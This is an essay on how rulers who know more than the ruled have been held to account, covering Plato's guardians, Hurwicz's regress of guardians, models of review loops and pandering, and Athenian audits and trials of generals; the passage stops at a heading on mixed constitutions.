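# Who guards the guardians: how rulers who know more than the ruled have been held to account

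## Why it is hard to check rulers who know more than you

Accountability means that officials must explain their actions to someone who can reward, punish or remove them. Ministers answer to parliament in this way, mayors to voters, and company managers to their boards. This works well enough when both sides understand the job, but often they don't. Generals and central bankers know things that most people affected by their decisions will never learn, and nobody outside the office can see some of what officials know, such as secret reports and their own motives. The knowledge gap is the difference between what rulers know and what those who judge them can know or understand.

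People who judge rulers far more knowledgeable than themselves will sometimes punish good decisions and reward bad ones. That is an argument for leaving rulers alone, but rulers whom nobody judges may rule badly or in their own interest. Classical Athens, republican Rome, Venice and imperial China all built institutions to deal with this problem, and political parties, universities and the designers of AI systems have faced it since.

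### Guards for the guards

The question "Who will guard the guards?" comes from a joke about adultery. In *Satire 6*, a Roman tirade against marriage from the early second century AD, Juvenal's friends advise him to lock up his wife, and he replies that she will start with the guards. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate found a longer version of the passage in a manuscript, though editors still dispute which of the lines are Juvenal's own. In this version, the guards know about the affair but keep quiet because they get a share in it. A check on rulers can therefore fail because the judge cannot see what they are doing, or because the judge has been given a reason to keep quiet.

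Some five centuries earlier, Plato's *Republic* (1930, Paul Shorey's translation) described an ideal city protected by a class of guardians. When Socrates remarks that guardians must not get drunk, his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Glaucon is talking about drink, though writers often quote his line as a trusting answer to Juvenal's cynical question. Plato was not especially trusting. A little later Socrates says that nothing could be more shameful than for shepherds to breed dogs that turn on the sheep, and much of the scheme that follows is meant to keep the guardians from turning on the citizens.

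The scheme works on the guardians before they have power. They are trained in music and gymnastics, and from childhood their elders test whether they hold on to the belief that they must always do what they think best for the city. There are three sorts of test, because Socrates thinks a person can lose a true belief against his will in three ways: by being argued out of it or forgetting it, through pain, and through pleasure or fear. Only someone who keeps the belief as a boy, as a youth and as a grown man becomes a ruler. The city also tells everyone a founding myth, the "noble lie", that the earth bore all the citizens as brothers and a god mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron or brass into the farmers and craftsmen. The myth includes an order for rulers to send their own children down to the workshops if they turn out to be brass, and to promote a craftsman's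 golden child. This is a rule against entrenchment, in which a ruling group makes itself or its heirs hard to replace.

Socrates then declines to vouch for the guardians' education, saying only that they need the right one, whatever it is. So Plato adds a second safeguard by restricting how they live. They own nothing beyond necessities, eat together, and may not touch gold or silver. The other citizens pay them in food, in amounts that leave no surplus at the end of the year. Others may enter their houses and storerooms at will, which makes hoarding difficult. Plato reasons that a guardian with land and money of his own will become a householder, and then his fellow citizens' master and enemy. A later book extends the sharing to wives and children.

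Even if these safeguards left rulers with no reason to steal, they could still love honour or power too much, or be sincerely wrong about a war, and nobody else in the city would have the standing to say so. The people who run the tests for new rulers are those who passed them, so one bad generation could pick the next.

Plato's *Laws* (1926, R. G. Bury's translation), a later dialogue that drafts the laws for a new colony in Crete, sets up a board of auditors who must examine the accounts and conduct of every public official. The main speaker admits that it is hard to find an "officer of officers" better than the officials he examines. He compares the auditors to the ropes and girders that hold a ship's hull together, because the state falls apart if they are bad.

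Once a year all the citizens meet in a sanctuary to elect auditors. Each citizen names the man he thinks best in every respect, who must be at least fifty and may not be himself. The half with the most votes stay on the list, and the citizens vote again, halving the list until three remain. Twelve auditors take office in the first year, and three more join each year after. Each serves until he is seventy-five. They divide the public offices into twelve groups, investigate them, and post a notice in the marketplace of what each official should suffer or pay.

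An official who thinks the verdict unjust can take the auditors before a court of select judges. If he wins, he may prosecute them. If he loses, his penalty doubles (unless it was death). Any citizen may also indict an auditor who behaves badly after his election. The law-wardens, the retired auditors and the select judges hear the case together, and an auditor they convict loses his office and the grand public tomb that goes with it. A prosecutor who wins less than a fifth of the votes pays a fine that rises with his wealth, from two minas to twelve.

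Plato, who attacked the Athenian practice of letting laymen judge experts, gives the citizens of his colony only a limited popular check, meaning a power of ordinary people to select, question, punish or remove rulers. They elect the auditors and may accuse them, but a court of experienced officials decides the case. Since the auditors examine all public offices, the law-wardens on that court have presumably been audited themselves, so the auditors judge men who may later judge them.

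### The regress of guardians

If every guard set over rulers needs another guard, the line of guards never ends. This is the regress of guardians. Leonid Hurwicz (2007) examined it in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, using the tools of his field, mechanism design. That field studies how to write rules that bring about a desired result when people follow their own interests.

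Economists describe a set of rules as a game, with a list of moves for each player and a result for every combination of moves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only his or her own move. Hurwicz argued, against those who conclude that such an equilibrium needs no police, that the list contains only legal moves and real people also have illegal ones. A guard who cannot do better by any other permitted move may do much better by taking a bribe. On Hurwicz's strongest definition, enforcement succeeds when, for every player and every illegal move, there is some legal move that the player prefers. Somebody has to bring that about by catching and punishing offenders, but that person has illegal moves too and so also needs a guard, and so on without end.

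Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too gloomy about guarding the guardians, and described several ways to end the chain of guards. The simplest are physical devices, such as spikes at a car park exit that slash the tyres of anyone driving out the wrong way, or the island, too far out to swim from, where some tribes in Washington state once left offenders. He ranked these as probably the least important. They work only for rules that a physical barrier can enforce, and no such device exists to prevent bad war plans.

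Another possible solution relies on people for whom Hurwicz coined the word "intervenors". They sincerely want the rules kept and have the power, money or standing to make lower guards behave. He gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it, and thought such people were rare but did exist. He noted that Glaucon in effect assumed all guardians are intervenors. Hurwicz's lecture leaves open how a public that cannot observe its rulers' motives could tell an intervenor from someone pretending to be one.

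Elections can check officials without requiring them to be unusually virtuous. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors have to win elections. The voters then act as a third level of guards. They are also the people the police guard, so they suffer when policing is bad and have a reason to vote the supervisors out. Even without elections, ambition can lead officials to expose corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs, until senior judicial officials organised a sting that led to arrests and helped the officials' careers. He also imagined three guards in a circle, where the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

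Hurwicz's circle of guardians holds if watching "implies being successful in creating truthful behavior". That is a demanding condition, and Juvenal's guards watched without meeting it. Voters can only dismiss an official for corruption they notice. Citizens notice when they have to pay bribes, but they may not notice when their central bank sets the wrong interest rate. Hurwicz's examples are nearly all about dishonesty, where the facts are hard to get but easy to understand once somebody has them.

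### Who reviews whom

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak's "On Accountability and Hierarchy" (*American Political Science Review*, 2024) uses mathematics to study circles of review. It represents an organisation as a set of points joined by arrows, where an arrow from one person to another means that the first reviews the second's performance. Nobody reviews himself, and no part of the organisation is disconnected from the rest. "Universal accountability" means that everyone has at least one reviewer.

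Bendor and Swistak's first theorem is that no finite organisation can have universal accountability without a loop, a chain of reviews that returns to where it started. If everyone has a reviewer, you can go from any person to their reviewer, then to the reviewer's reviewer, and so on without end. Because the number of people is finite, you eventually return to someone you have already passed. An infinite staff could avoid this, with person 2 reviewing person 1, person 3 reviewing person 2, and so on for ever. So could a staff whose topmost member is perfect and needs no review. Kings who said they answered only to God were relying on this second exception, but as Bendor and Swistak point out, their subjects had no way to know whether the claim was true. Glaucon's guardian who needs no guard relies on the same exception.

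Not every loop helps. Let Caesar review Pompey, Pompey review Crassus and Crassus review Caesar, and let the three of them review everybody else. All have a reviewer. The three can also agree to overlook one another's faults at everyone else's expense. This is Hurwicz's circle of guards with the collusion put back in. Bendor and Swistak therefore define an oligarchy as the smallest group whose members between them review everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, while nobody outside reviews any of them. An autocrat is an oligarchy of one. (Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democrats, believed that large organisations drift into this condition of their own accord.)

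The second theorem gives an exact test. An organisation is neither an autocracy nor an oligarchy if and only if a loop connects every pair of its members. If chains of reviews run from every member to every other, then any inner circle has at least one arrow coming into it from outside. If some pair has no loop between them, the members can be sorted into separate clusters, each made up of people connected by loops. At least one cluster will have no arrow coming in from outside. All such clusters together are the oligarchy, or the autocrat if they contain only one person.

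Suppose a country consists of a general, a minister, a president and the voters. The president reviews the minister, the minister reviews the general, and the general reviews the voters when they serve as soldiers. Without elections, nobody reviews the president, who is an autocrat. If the voters review the president, the chain becomes a loop in which each of the four reviews every other, directly or indirectly. A mixed constitution, which divides power among one, few and many so that each can obstruct the others, adds more checks, for instance between judges and legislators.

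A drawback of the election is that voters know less about government than the president does. But the president may know nothing about commanding an army, and the minister who reviews the general may not either. Bendor and Swistak call a review a "Weberian tension", after the sociologist Max Weber, when the person under review has a specialty that the direct reviewer lacks. Suppose the general knows war, the minister administration and the president electoral politics, while the voters have no specialty. The full loop then contains three tensions, and abolishing elections would remove only one of them.

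Bendor and Swistak define a class of specialists as a group whose top member has mastered everything the others in it know. They show that in an organisation with several classes, c in number, an autocracy has at least c − 1 tensions between authority and expertise, and a democracy whose members differ in expertise has at least c. An autocrat can remove them all only by mastering every specialty in the organisation. Bendor and Swistak estimate that top expertise takes about ten years to acquire, so a fifty-year career has room for at most five fields. An organisation with several classes can avoid these tensions only as an oligarchy in which top specialists answer only to top specialists of their own kind. They compare this to the Japanese army and navy in the Second World War, whose war aims nobody ever reconciled.

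Dictatorship does not solve the problem of amateurs judging experts. Kaiser Wilhelm II was incompetent in military matters and did not answer to parliament or voters. After the military pushed him aside in 1916, two generals, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, in effect headed Germany's government, and they answered to nobody. Sara Harrison (2024), in *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs*, an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Bendor's summary that ill-informed voters are "just the tip of the iceberg".

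The theorems are sound, but they consider only who reviews whom, not how good each review is. A president who must judge a physicist has advisers and a strong motive to listen to them, while a voter has one vote among millions and limited time. The model counts each of these reviews as one tension. It also treats reviews of very different things as equivalent. In the example, the general judges whether the soldier obeys orders, but nobody judges whether the soldier voted wisely, so closing the loop does not make voters answer for how they use their power over the president. Ten officials in a single chain of command would also pass the test if the tenth reviewed the first, though few people would call the result a democracy. Bendor and Swistak admit that they gave up detail for generality. They do establish that in any modern government some amateurs will have to judge some specialists. Whether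 the amateurs can do it well depends on what they need to know.

### What the judge needs to know

A lay judge, who rules on an official's conduct without having the official's expertise, sometimes has an easy job. Bendor and Swistak call a tension easy when good information about performance exists and hard when it does not. The record of a veterans' hospital director, for example, is fairly easy to measure, while a secretary of state's is not. Harrison reports that Bendor made the same point about climate science, saying that if the models kept getting it wrong, people should stop listening to the scientists who built them. Citizens can judge this without being able to build a model, because they can check its forecasts against the weather.

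Judging rulers by results narrows the knowledge gap a great deal where results are quick and clear, but works badly where they are not. A general may lose a well-planned battle to a storm, or win a reckless one. A policy may take twenty years to show its effects, by which time the official has retired. Even then, the judges see only what happened, not what the rejected policy would have done.

The alternative is to judge procedure by asking whether the official took bribes, whether the accounts balance, and whether he sought the advice the law required and stayed within his orders. A lay judge can answer these questions without knowing strategy or economics, if the records are accurate. But an honest, incompetent official will pass, and an official who expects such an examination will take care that his records look in order.

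The timing of a check also matters. A check before office, such as an examination, an election or Plato's tests of character, can keep a bad ruler out, but the judges have to predict how the candidate will rule. A check after office, such as an audit or a trial, gives them the most evidence but comes after the damage is done. During a ruler's time in office, some states use an inspectorate, whose officials watch and accuse other officials, and others allow a recall, a vote that removes an official before the term ends. Rotation, which limits how long or how often one person may hold an office, requires no judgement of the ruler, so it removes good rulers as well as bad ones.

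Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *Accountability* (2014) that officials bear much of the responsibility for closing the gap between what they know and what the public knows. He separates two kinds of accountability. In forensic accountability, a tribunal measures someone's conduct against an established standard, as a court does. In agent accountability, a person who acts on another's behalf owes that person an account, and that person decides what standards to judge it by. An estate agent, for example, may not tell a client to find out for herself what he has been doing. He has to tell her, as far as he can in terms she understands. If rulers are the people's agents, they owe the people the same, and public ignorance is then partly a failure by officials to do their job.

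Waldron makes a good case that officials have a duty to give an account, but the duty does less to ensure that they carry it out. The official who writes the account also chooses what goes into it, and the client may be unable to spot what is missing. Waldron holds that the duty exists even when nobody is thinking of a sanction. That may be right as a matter of ethics, but an official who reports to people with no power over him has little reason to report truthfully, so the definition of accountability should include the power to reward, punish or remove.

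### When the check makes a good official choose badly

Power over an official can also do harm, even when the official is honest, because it can lead to pandering, which means choosing what the people judging the official believe is right over what the official knows is right. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled pandering in 2001, and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole did so in 2004. A much simpler example shows how it happens.

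An official must choose between policies A and B. The public thinks there is a 60% chance that A is right, but the official has studied the matter and knows that B is right. Choosing the right policy is worth 2 to the official, and keeping office is worth 10. With probability q, the public learns how the policy turned out before deciding whether to keep the official. If it learns the result, it keeps the official only if the choice was right. Otherwise, it relies on its own opinion and keeps the official only if the choice was A.

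Choosing B gives the official 2 for certain and 10 more if the public learns the result, which happens with probability q, so B is worth 2 + 10q on average. Choosing A gives the official nothing for the policy and 10 if the public does not learn the result, so A is worth 10(1 − q). The official chooses B only if 2 + 10q is at least 10(1 − q), which means q must be at least 0.4. At q = 0.25, A is worth 7.5 and B only 4.5, so the official picks A despite knowing that it is wrong.

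If A had been the right policy, the official would have picked it too. So at q = 0.25 the public gets A whichever policy is right. If the public's opinion is well calibrated, it gets the right policy 60 per cent of the time, as often as if it had decided without the official.

Officials have more reason to pander when office is worth more to them. If office is worth 100, the official chooses B, the right policy, only when q, the chance that the public learns which policy was right, is at least 0.49. If office is worth 2, no more than the right policy, the official chooses B even when the public never learns anything. Plato's guardians, who own no property and are paid only in food, would have little reason to pander, and neither would an official in a last permitted term, whom voters can't re-elect.

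All this assumes that the official wants what is good for the public, but that the public is not sure of this. If people were sure that the official was both informed and well-meaning, the choice of B would be evidence for B, and they would have no reason to punish it. Their rule makes sense only if some officials are ignorant or corrupt and people cannot tell which.

So put a corrupt official into the same office. This one cares nothing for good policy and collects 3 from a contractor whenever the wrong policy goes through. With no check at all, the corrupt official always chooses wrongly. Now bring back the public, at q = 0.25. When A is right, choosing A keeps the office for certain and is worth 10, while B brings the contractor's 3 and then dismissal. The official chooses A. When B is right, A is worth 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 and B only 2.5, and the official chooses A again. The corrupt official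 has ended up exactly where the honest one did. The same sums for other values of q show how often each gets the policy right:

| | Honest official | Corrupt official |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Check, q = 0.25 | 60% | 60% |
| Check, q = 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Check, q = 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

When the public is ignorant, the value of the check depends on how many officials are honest. At q = 0.25, the public does better without the check if more than 60 per cent of them are honest, and better with it if fewer are. It can't easily find out how many are, because corrupt officials will also claim to be honest. Once q reaches 0.4, honest officials stop pandering and the check does no harm. The public can get there without learning its rulers' trade, but it has to hear how things turned out before it votes. An audit that waits for the results, or an inspector who publishes them early,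 can provide that information.

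## Athens: examinations, audits and trials of generals

Athens audited every official at the end of his term, when people could see how things had turned out, and left the verdict to ordinary citizens. From 508 to 322 BC, apart from two short oligarchies, the city's adult male citizens governed it directly. Any of them could vote in the Assembly, which decided on war, peace and money. Separate lotteries picked jurors for the courts and the five hundred members of the Council, which prepared the Assembly's business. Women, slaves and foreign residents had no vote. Generals were the hardest officials to judge, since they often fought hundreds of miles away.

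### A general's year in office

*The Athenian Constitution*, by Aristotle or, some scholars think, one of his pupils, describes how the system worked in the 330s and 320s BC. The Athenians divided the year into ten periods of 35 or 36 days, called prytanies, and elected the next year's ten generals after the sixth, when the omens were good. Suppose the Assembly elects a man to command the heavy infantry.

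An elected general had to pass an examination, the *dokimasia*, in a law court before he took office. Aristotle lists the questions put to the archons, who were senior civil officials. An examiner asked the candidate who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family had its shrines and tomb, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served on campaign. He then asked if anyone wanted to accuse the candidate. The political theorist Matthew Landauer explains in "Accountability and Unaccountability in Athenian Democracy", the first chapter of *Dangerous Counsel*, that any citizen could use the occasion to make a candidate defend his whole way of life. After the oligarchic coup of 404 BC, juries rejected some men for sympathising with the oligarchs. A rejected candidate lost the post but faced no other penalty. The questions did not test whether a man could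 command an army, which the Assembly had already decided when it elected him.

In each prytany the Assembly voted on whether the generals were doing their duty. A general who lost the vote stood trial. If the jury convicted him, it decided his punishment, and if it acquitted him, he returned to his command. Morassi (2022), in *War Mandates in the Peloponnesian War*, points out that the evidence for these regular votes comes from the fourth century, so the generals who fought Sparta in the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC) may not have faced them. Once in each prytany, any citizen could also impeach a general before the Assembly. Impeachment (*eisangelia*) was for the gravest offences, such as treason or plotting against the democracy, and a conviction could mean death.

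The audit, or *euthynai*, comes at the end of the year. The general hands his accounts to ten auditors chosen by lot, who bring him before a jury. If the jury finds that he stole money or took bribes, he repays ten times the sum. For lesser misconduct he pays what the jury decides, or double if he is late. Even if he passes, anyone can still complain about his conduct. For three days, ten examiners sit in the marketplace, each by the statue of the hero of one of the ten citizen tribes. The accuser writes the complaint on a whitened tablet, with his own name and the penalty he thinks fitting. If the examiner finds the charge convincing, he passes it on towards the courts, where a jury makes the final decision. Faraguna's *Magistrates’ Accountability and Epigraphic Documents* treats the yearly handover of money and equipment to the next officials as a third stage of the audit.

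Athens had no public prosecutor, so these procedures depended on volunteers to bring charges. To deter frivolous charges, the law fined a prosecutor in a public case 1,000 drachmas if he won less than a fifth of the votes, and barred him from bringing such cases again. Jurors earned half a drachma a day, so the fine equalled 2,000 days of jury pay. But for most of this period, a man who brought an impeachment, the procedure most dangerous to a general, ran no such risk.

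Athens chose its jurors by lot to stop anyone from bribing them. They had to be over thirty and free of debts to the state. On the morning of a trial, each man's boxwood ticket went into a chest, and an archon drew black and white dice to decide which men would serve. Each man chosen drew a lettered counter that told him which court to go to, and an attendant gave him a staff in that court's colour so that he could not slip into another. Further lots decided who would run the water-clock that timed the speeches and who would count the votes. A defendant could not bribe his jurors in advance because nobody knew who they would be, and there were too many of them. Even a private lawsuit had 201 or 401 jurors, and Faraguna cites a plan to try the statesman Pericles over his accounts before 1,500. Aristotle thought it sensible to give such powers to the people because small groups are easier to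 corrupt than large ones.

### Why the Athenians elected their generals

Athens chose nearly all its routine officials by lottery, including the auditors, the market inspectors and the board that ran the prison. A man could hold each of these posts only once, except for a seat on the Council, which he could hold twice. The lottery spread office widely and made it harder to buy. Aristotle reports that the city took the choice of most officials away from its local districts because they had been selling the posts.

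The Athenians elected all their military officers instead of choosing them by lot, and let them serve any number of terms, whereas Sparta banned a second term as admiral. Edward Harris, in *The Rule of Law and Military Organisation in the Greek Polis*, says the Athenians did so because they knew that command required expertise. He cites a fifth-century BC pamphleteer, hostile to the democracy, who wrote that the common people never ask for a share by lot in the offices on which their safety depends.

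A general was an expert who commanded soldiers and could be re-elected without limit, so he was also the official most likely to seize power. Peisistratus, who made himself tyrant of Athens in the sixth century BC, had first won fame as a general. Harris argues that Greek cities split command among several generals, limited their terms to a year and audited them to prevent tyranny, and that each rule made it harder to win wars. Matteo Zaccarini, in a chapter of Barbato, Canevaro and Esu's *Rediscovering Greek Institutions* (2025), shows that Athenian generals did a good deal of civil and financial administration, and more of it as time went on. The audit suited this part of the job well enough, since a jury could check a general's accounts much as it checked anyone else's.

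### How often generals faced impeachment

The historian Mogens Hansen counted 160 known Athenian generals between 432 and 355 BC, according to *‘So Mischievous a Beaste’?* (1985), an article on how the Athenians treated their politicians. They held about 300 of the period's 770 generalships. Thirty-three of the men, about one in five, faced impeachment, and others may have been brought down by different procedures.

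The risk in any one year was lower. If the 470 generalships we know nothing about led to impeachment as often as the others, about 11 per cent of all terms ended in it. If none of them did, the figure is about 4 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, because ancient writers were more likely to name a general who was put on trial than one whose year was uneventful.

Such counts also depend on what qualifies as an impeachment. Hansen often classed a trial as one because the Assembly had heard the case. Harris and Alberto Esu argued in 2021 that impeachments began like other public prosecutions, with a written charge that the accuser filed with a magistrate (Kucharski 2026, *How to Impeach in Classical Athens*). If so, a hearing in the Assembly does not show that a trial was an impeachment, and the number of reliably attested cases, against politicians as well as generals, falls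 from about 130 to 17.

Kucharski defends the older account, in which the accuser began in the Assembly. His best evidence is a speech that the orator Hyperides wrote for Lycophron, a man on trial by impeachment. Lycophron tells the jury that his relatives sent him the charges his accusers made in the Assembly "when they were submitting the eisangelia", and that they first accused him there. Harris has no source that directly describes the procedure he proposes. Kucharski seems to me to have the better case on where impeachments began, but he accepts that the Greek word eisangelia covers other procedures too, and that not every trial in the Assembly was an impeachment. So Hansen's count of 33 may be somewhat too high, though reclassifying some of those trials would not change how many generals were tried or sentenced to death.

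### The trial after Arginusae

In 406 BC an Athenian fleet under eight generals defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, off the coast of Asia Minor. Xenophon describes the aftermath in *Hellenica*. The generals planned to sail on against the other Spartan ships and left 47 vessels behind to pick up the crews of 12 wrecks. The captains in charge of the rescue included Theramenes and Thrasybulus, both former generals. A storm prevented the rescue, and many sailors drowned. The Assembly dismissed the generals, and six of the eight came home.

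The Council jailed the generals and sent them to the Assembly. Theramenes, one of the men responsible for the rescue, spoke against them and produced a letter in which they had blamed nothing but the storm. The generals had less time to reply than the law prescribed. They said they had given the job to competent captains and that the storm was at fault, and they called their pilots as witnesses. They had nearly won the Assembly over when it grew too dark to count hands. The meeting broke up, leaving the Council to propose a form of trial.

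A family festival followed. Xenophon says that Theramenes and his friends arranged for people with shaved heads and mourning clothes to attend the next meeting posing as relatives of the dead, and that they bribed a man called Callixeinus to accuse the generals before the Council. Diodorus, who wrote more than three centuries later, thought the mourners really were relatives. The Council adopted Callixeinus's motion that, since the Assembly had already heard both sides, the citizens should vote immediately, with a single vote on all the generals and death as the penalty.

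Callixeinus's proposal denied the generals a proper defence and the separate trials to which Athenian defendants had a right. Euryptolemus, a kinsman of one of the generals, served a summons on Callixeinus for making an unconstitutional proposal. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing what they liked. When another speaker moved to judge the objectors by the same vote as the generals, Euryptolemus and his friends withdrew the summons. Some of the presiding officers still refused to put Callixeinus's motion to the vote. The crowd threatened to prosecute them too, and all of them gave way except the philosopher Socrates.

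Euryptolemus was still able to speak, and he asked for separate trials, with time set aside for the accusers, the defence and the vote. Xenophon records that the Assembly first voted for this, but that a man named Menecles objected, and it voted again and chose the Council's motion. It condemned all eight generals, and the six in Athens were executed. The Athenians soon repented and voted to bring complaints against those who had deceived them. Callixeinus escaped before his trial. He later returned to Athens, where everybody hated him, and starved to death.

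Xenophon admired Socrates and had little love for democracy, and other Athenians saw the generals differently. An argument in a speech by Lysias implies that they were guilty (Kapellos 2019, *Xenophon and Lysias on the Arginousai Trial*). Still, ignorance of naval warfare doesn't explain what went wrong, because many of the voters had rowed in the fleet and anyone could understand a pilot's evidence about a storm. While listening to that evidence, they were inclined to grant bail, but they voted for death at a meeting with no proper hearing, where the crowd threatened anyone who objected.

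Harris blames the executions for Athens losing the war, arguing that incompetent replacements let the Spartans capture the fleet at Aegospotami the next year. That is possible, but Conon, an experienced general whom the Assembly had kept, was also one of the commanders there.

### Nicias outside Syracuse

The prospect of a trial can also affect generals who are never tried. In 413 BC an Athenian army was losing its siege of Syracuse, in Sicily. After a failed night attack, the general Demosthenes (not the later orator) wanted to leave, and his colleague Eurymedon agreed. Their fellow general Nicias refused. According to Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Nicias argued that the Athenians would never forgive a withdrawal they had not voted for. The men judging the generals, he said, would not have seen the facts and would believe whatever a clever speaker told them. He also expected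 the soldiers who were now complaining about their desperate position to say at home that their generals had been bribed to leave. He would rather die at the hands of the enemy than be put to death unjustly by his own city.

Nicias delayed the retreat from Syracuse until even he agreed that the army should leave. Then the moon was eclipsed, and he insisted on waiting another 27 days. The Syracusans destroyed the whole force.

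Nicias's refusal to retreat from Syracuse looks like pandering with an army at stake, but he had grounds to fear an Athenian jury. Athens had sent three generals to Sicily between 427 and 425 BC. When they came home in 424 after making peace, it exiled two and fined the third on the charge that they had taken bribes to leave. The one it fined, Eurymedon, was now with Nicias and arguing for retreat despite the same threat. Nicias also had another reason to stay. Thucydides says in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* that Nicias had private information that Syracuse was running out of money and that a party inside the city wanted to surrender. He was undecided, and the thought of an Athenian jury made it easier to stay. Thucydides was hardly neutral about such juries, since he had himself gone into exile after losing a city as a general.

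The next year another general, Phrynichus, chose to retreat, as Nicias had refused to do. He commanded a fleet in the Aegean and learned that a large enemy force was coming. His colleagues wanted to fight, but he said he would never take a foolish risk just to avoid a reproach of disgrace, and withdrew. Morassi uses the case to show that generals had the authority to retreat. He finds that the Assembly usually set the aims of a campaign and left the methods to the generals, and that detailed instructions are rare in the sources. Nicias could therefore have withdrawn. But that winter a politician accused Phrynichus of betraying an ally whom his retreat had left exposed, and the Assembly dismissed him.

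Jennifer Tolbert Roberts, in *Accountability in Athenian Government* (1982), took a broadly favourable view of Athenian severity, and there is a lot to say for it. No general made himself tyrant between 508 and 322 BC. Men went on standing for the office, and most of those we know of were never impeached. The Athenians could also change their minds, as when they fined Pericles in 430 BC and soon afterwards elected him general again. Roberts suggests that the generals whom Athens punished in 424 BC may have been to blame for their slow progress to Sicily. *‘So Mischievous a Beaste’?* answers that slowness would not justify convicting them of bribery. I think that is right. A jury that cannot tell whether a campaign was badly run can still form an opinion about whether the general is dishonest, so accusers had good reason to turn disputes about strategy into charges of corruption.

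Severity did the most harm when the penalty was death. Faraguna retells a story from the orator Antiphon about a board of ten treasurers whom the Athenians condemned over missing money. They had executed nine when they learned what had really happened to the money, and the tenth, Sosias, was saved. The story may not be true, since Antiphon told it in a speech for a man on trial for murder and nobody else mentions it. But the weakness it describes was real. The Athenians could not undo the executions of the generals of Arginusae, as they could re-elect Pericles after punishing him.

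### Plato's doctors and Aristotle's dinner guests

Plato turned the Athenian audit into a thought experiment in the *Statesman*, a dialogue of the mid-fourth century BC. In it, people decide that doctors and ships' pilots are abusing them. They call an assembly, where anyone may give an opinion on drugs or navigation, and make whatever the majority approves into written law. Each year they choose doctors and pilots by lot and require them to follow these laws. At the end of the year a jury, also drawn by lot, audits them. Anyone may accuse a pilot of breaking the rules, and the jury sets his punishment or fine. Anyone who investigates medicine or navigation beyond the rules can be prosecuted for corrupting the young, one of the charges on which Socrates was executed. The young man listening replies that under such laws all the arts would perish and life would not be worth living.

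Plato's speaker says that a ruler with real knowledge would need no laws, but that people do not believe such a man exists and could not easily recognise him. Keeping strictly to the laws is therefore the second-best course. Rigid rules do harm, but he says it would be even worse if officials ignored them for money or favours.

Athens elected its generals, re-elected the ones it liked and mostly let them choose their own tactics, which is not how the city in Plato's thought experiment treats its pilots. Plato's point about the audit is harder to dismiss, because his pilot does what will look right to the jury, and Nicias partly did the same.

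Aristotle takes up the same example in the *Politics* (book III, chapter 11). He first raises the objection that only a doctor can judge a doctor, so only experts should elect and audit officials. He answers that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a dinner better than the cook. He also argues that people who are unimpressive one by one may judge better together than a few experts, because each notices a different part and between them they notice everything. He compares this to a dinner to which many contribute, which can be better than one that a single host pays for. He adds that this may not be true of every crowd. He would let ordinary citizens act as a body to elect and audit officials, but not hold the highest offices individually.

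The argument that users can judge an expert's work fits Athenian generals better than it fits most experts, because the voters were also the soldiers and rowers. They knew whether they had been fed and whether a commander had panicked. But nobody in Athens could know from experience how a decision not taken would have turned out, such as the retreat that Nicias didn't order. The voters at home had not seen the campaign either. Nicias complained about this, but he also distrusted the soldiers who had been there.

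Aristotle's argument about numbers depends on people making their mistakes independently, a condition he doesn't state. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a majority can be right more often than its members. If each of 501 jurors has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 99 per cent of the time. But if some shared influence lowers each juror's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 1 per cent of the time. A row of mourners in the Assembly is a shared influence, and so is a crowd that shouts down one side. The Athenian courts, where both sides had timed speeches and the jurors voted without debate, came closer to meeting the condition than the Assembly did in 406 BC.

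### Nobody audited the people

Prosecuting a politician in 330 BC, the orator Aeschines told the jury that in Athens nobody who took part in public affairs was unaccountable. Landauer points out that the jurors themselves were the exception. Nobody could question or punish a juror, or a citizen in the Assembly, for how he voted. Landauer quotes Roberts: "A man could be impeached for giving bad advice, but not for taking it." Generals could arrest or fine citizens for insubordination on campaign, but not for their votes.

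The Greeks called a ruler who answered to nobody a "tyrant". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Landauer compares the Athenian people to a tyrant. Both listened to advisers who risked death for giving unwelcome advice. The crowd at the Arginusae trial claimed a tyrant's freedom when it insisted on doing whatever it wished, and it later regretted the result and blamed Callixeinus.

The comparison is fair for advisers, since a general had as much to fear from an angry Assembly as a courtier did from an angry king. In other ways the people were less like a tyrant. No voter could do much alone or keep the proceeds for himself, and the Assembly sometimes changed its mind in time. In 427 BC it ordered the execution of all the men of Mytilene, a rebel city, and reversed the order the next day. The people also suffered from their own mistakes. Landauer observes that the Athenians lost their own ships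 and lives through their decision to invade Sicily.

Farid Abdel-Nour and Brad Cook offered another defence in *As If They Could Be Brought to Account* (2014). They accept that citizens answered to no one, but argue that the Athenians managed the problem by expecting citizens to justify their votes to an imagined authority. According to a passage quoted in Equality by Lot's *How Athenians Managed the Political Unaccountability of Citizens* (2014), some Athenian practices placed a citizen's decisions under the gaze of other citizens, and others under that of the gods or of an audience inside his own head. The jurors' oath is one example. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026), published in *Political Theory*, discusses the subject as "reflexive accountability". It argues that popular unaccountability is part of what makes a regime democratic and persists in a modified form in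 modern representative democracies.

Speakers in the courts tried to make jurors feel watched. Around 340 BC the prosecutor Apollodorus asked a jury what they would say to their wives, daughters and mothers, who would want to know where they had been that day and how they had voted. The question may have made some jurors more careful, but nobody at home could punish them for a bad answer, and they could lie about their votes because the ballot was secret.

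## Mixed constitutions: from republican Rome to the United States

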